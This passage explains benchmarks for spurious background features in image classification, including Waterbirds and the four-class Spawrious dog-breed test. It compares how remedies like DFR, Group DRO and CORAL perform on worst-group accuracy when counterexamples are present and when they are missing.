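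Bell and colleagues looked for a better explanation in how much of a task's difficulty comes from the misleading feature. They trained one network normally and another with extra weight on rare groups, then compared how well each predicted the worst group. A high score on their scale means the extra weight helped a lot. CelebA scored 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32 and NICO++ −0.47. They found that the more valid tests tended to agree with tests that had similar scores. Two-class tasks can also have low scores. For example, telling cats from dogs, indoors or outdoors, scored 0.18.

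They then tried to predict which method would work best on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world in 42 classes. Of the tests, NICO++ had the score closest to Dollar Street's, and the method that did best on NICO++ reached a worst-group accuracy of 59.25% on Dollar Street. Group DRO, which had the best average over all the tests, reached 58.65%. The choice of method hardly mattered here, probably because misleading features were not the main difficulty.

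### Tests with four classes

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built a harder test, *Spawrious*, with about 152,000 computer-generated images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They chose four classes partly to make lucky guesses less likely. Using four classes also allows a kind of misleading pattern that cannot occur with two.

In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background, as in Waterbirds. In the many-to-many version, each pair of breeds shares two backgrounds. In the hardest training set, for example, all the bulldogs and dachshunds are on beaches or in snow, and all the labradors and corgis are in mountains or deserts. The test images swap the backgrounds of the two pairs.

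In this version, the background narrows the answer from four breeds to two, and the network must use the dog's appearance to choose between them. It can learn a lot about dogs and still rely on the background to rule out half the breeds. When the backgrounds swap, it rules out the half that contains the correct breed. With only two classes, the background alone would give the answer, so this mixture of useful and misleading evidence can't arise in the same way.

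Lynch and colleagues found that the medium and hard many-to-many tasks were usually more difficult than the one-to-one tasks. On the hardest task, none of the six methods reached 70% accuracy, even though all scored 98% or 99% on new images with the familiar backgrounds.

Roder and Schweighofer (June 2026) made the newest comparison of two-class and four-class tests. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, they ran the same methods on Waterbirds, which has two classes, and Spawrious, which has four. They also trained on a version of Waterbirds without the two small groups, so that every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land. This helps separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of having counterexamples to the misleading pattern in the training data. In the one-to-one version of Spawrious, all four breeds sometimes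 appear on one common background, but in the many-to-many version no training image breaks the pattern.

The table shows worst-group accuracy for ordinary training and four remedies. DFR retrains only the last layer, on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. AFR also retrains the last layer, but gives more weight to examples the original network predicted poorly. CORAL trains the network to represent different groups similarly.

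| Method | Waterbirds, with counterexamples | Waterbirds, without | Spawrious one-to-one (hard), with | Spawrious many-to-many (hard), without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% | 71.7% | 51.3% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% | 64.5% | 39.1% |
| AFR | 78.6% | 22.2% | 54.7% | 41.3% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 80.1% | 47.1% |
| CORAL | 78.4% | 22.0% | 71.0% | 49.8% |

All four remedies beat ordinary training on the standard version of Waterbirds but did worse than ordinary training on the hardest many-to-many task. The missing counterexamples are enough to explain this reversal without the extra classes, because all four remedies also did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds without counterexamples, which still has two classes.

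The number of classes may still affect how the methods rank. With counterexamples available, DFR was the best of the four remedies on Waterbirds but fell behind ordinary training on the hard one-to-one task, where only Group DRO clearly helped. DFR beat ordinary training on the medium one-to-one task, by 45.2% to 34.5%, so it doesn't fail on every four-class task.

Methods that change the backgrounds performed much better with more classes. Roder and Schweighofer's own method trains a small network to separate each object from its background, then pastes the objects onto other backgrounds. It needs a few hundred hand-labelled images but no counterexamples. Its worst-group accuracy was 92.2% on Waterbirds without counterexamples and 64.3% on the hardest many-to-many task. On a new dataset with four kinds of vehicle, it reached 87.2%, while ordinary training and the four remedies all stayed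 below 10%.

Rankings can also change when the classes stay the same. In Lynch and colleagues' experiments on Spawrious, MMD-AAE had the best average with an 18-layer network, but with a 50-layer network it did about as well as ordinary training, which was the worst method. With the 50-layer network, they found that CORAL beat ordinary training by about nine percentage points in average accuracy on the hardest many-to-many task. Roder and Schweighofer, who also used a 50-layer network, found CORAL about one point behind. Both groups used the same four breeds, but they set up and tuned the methods differently.
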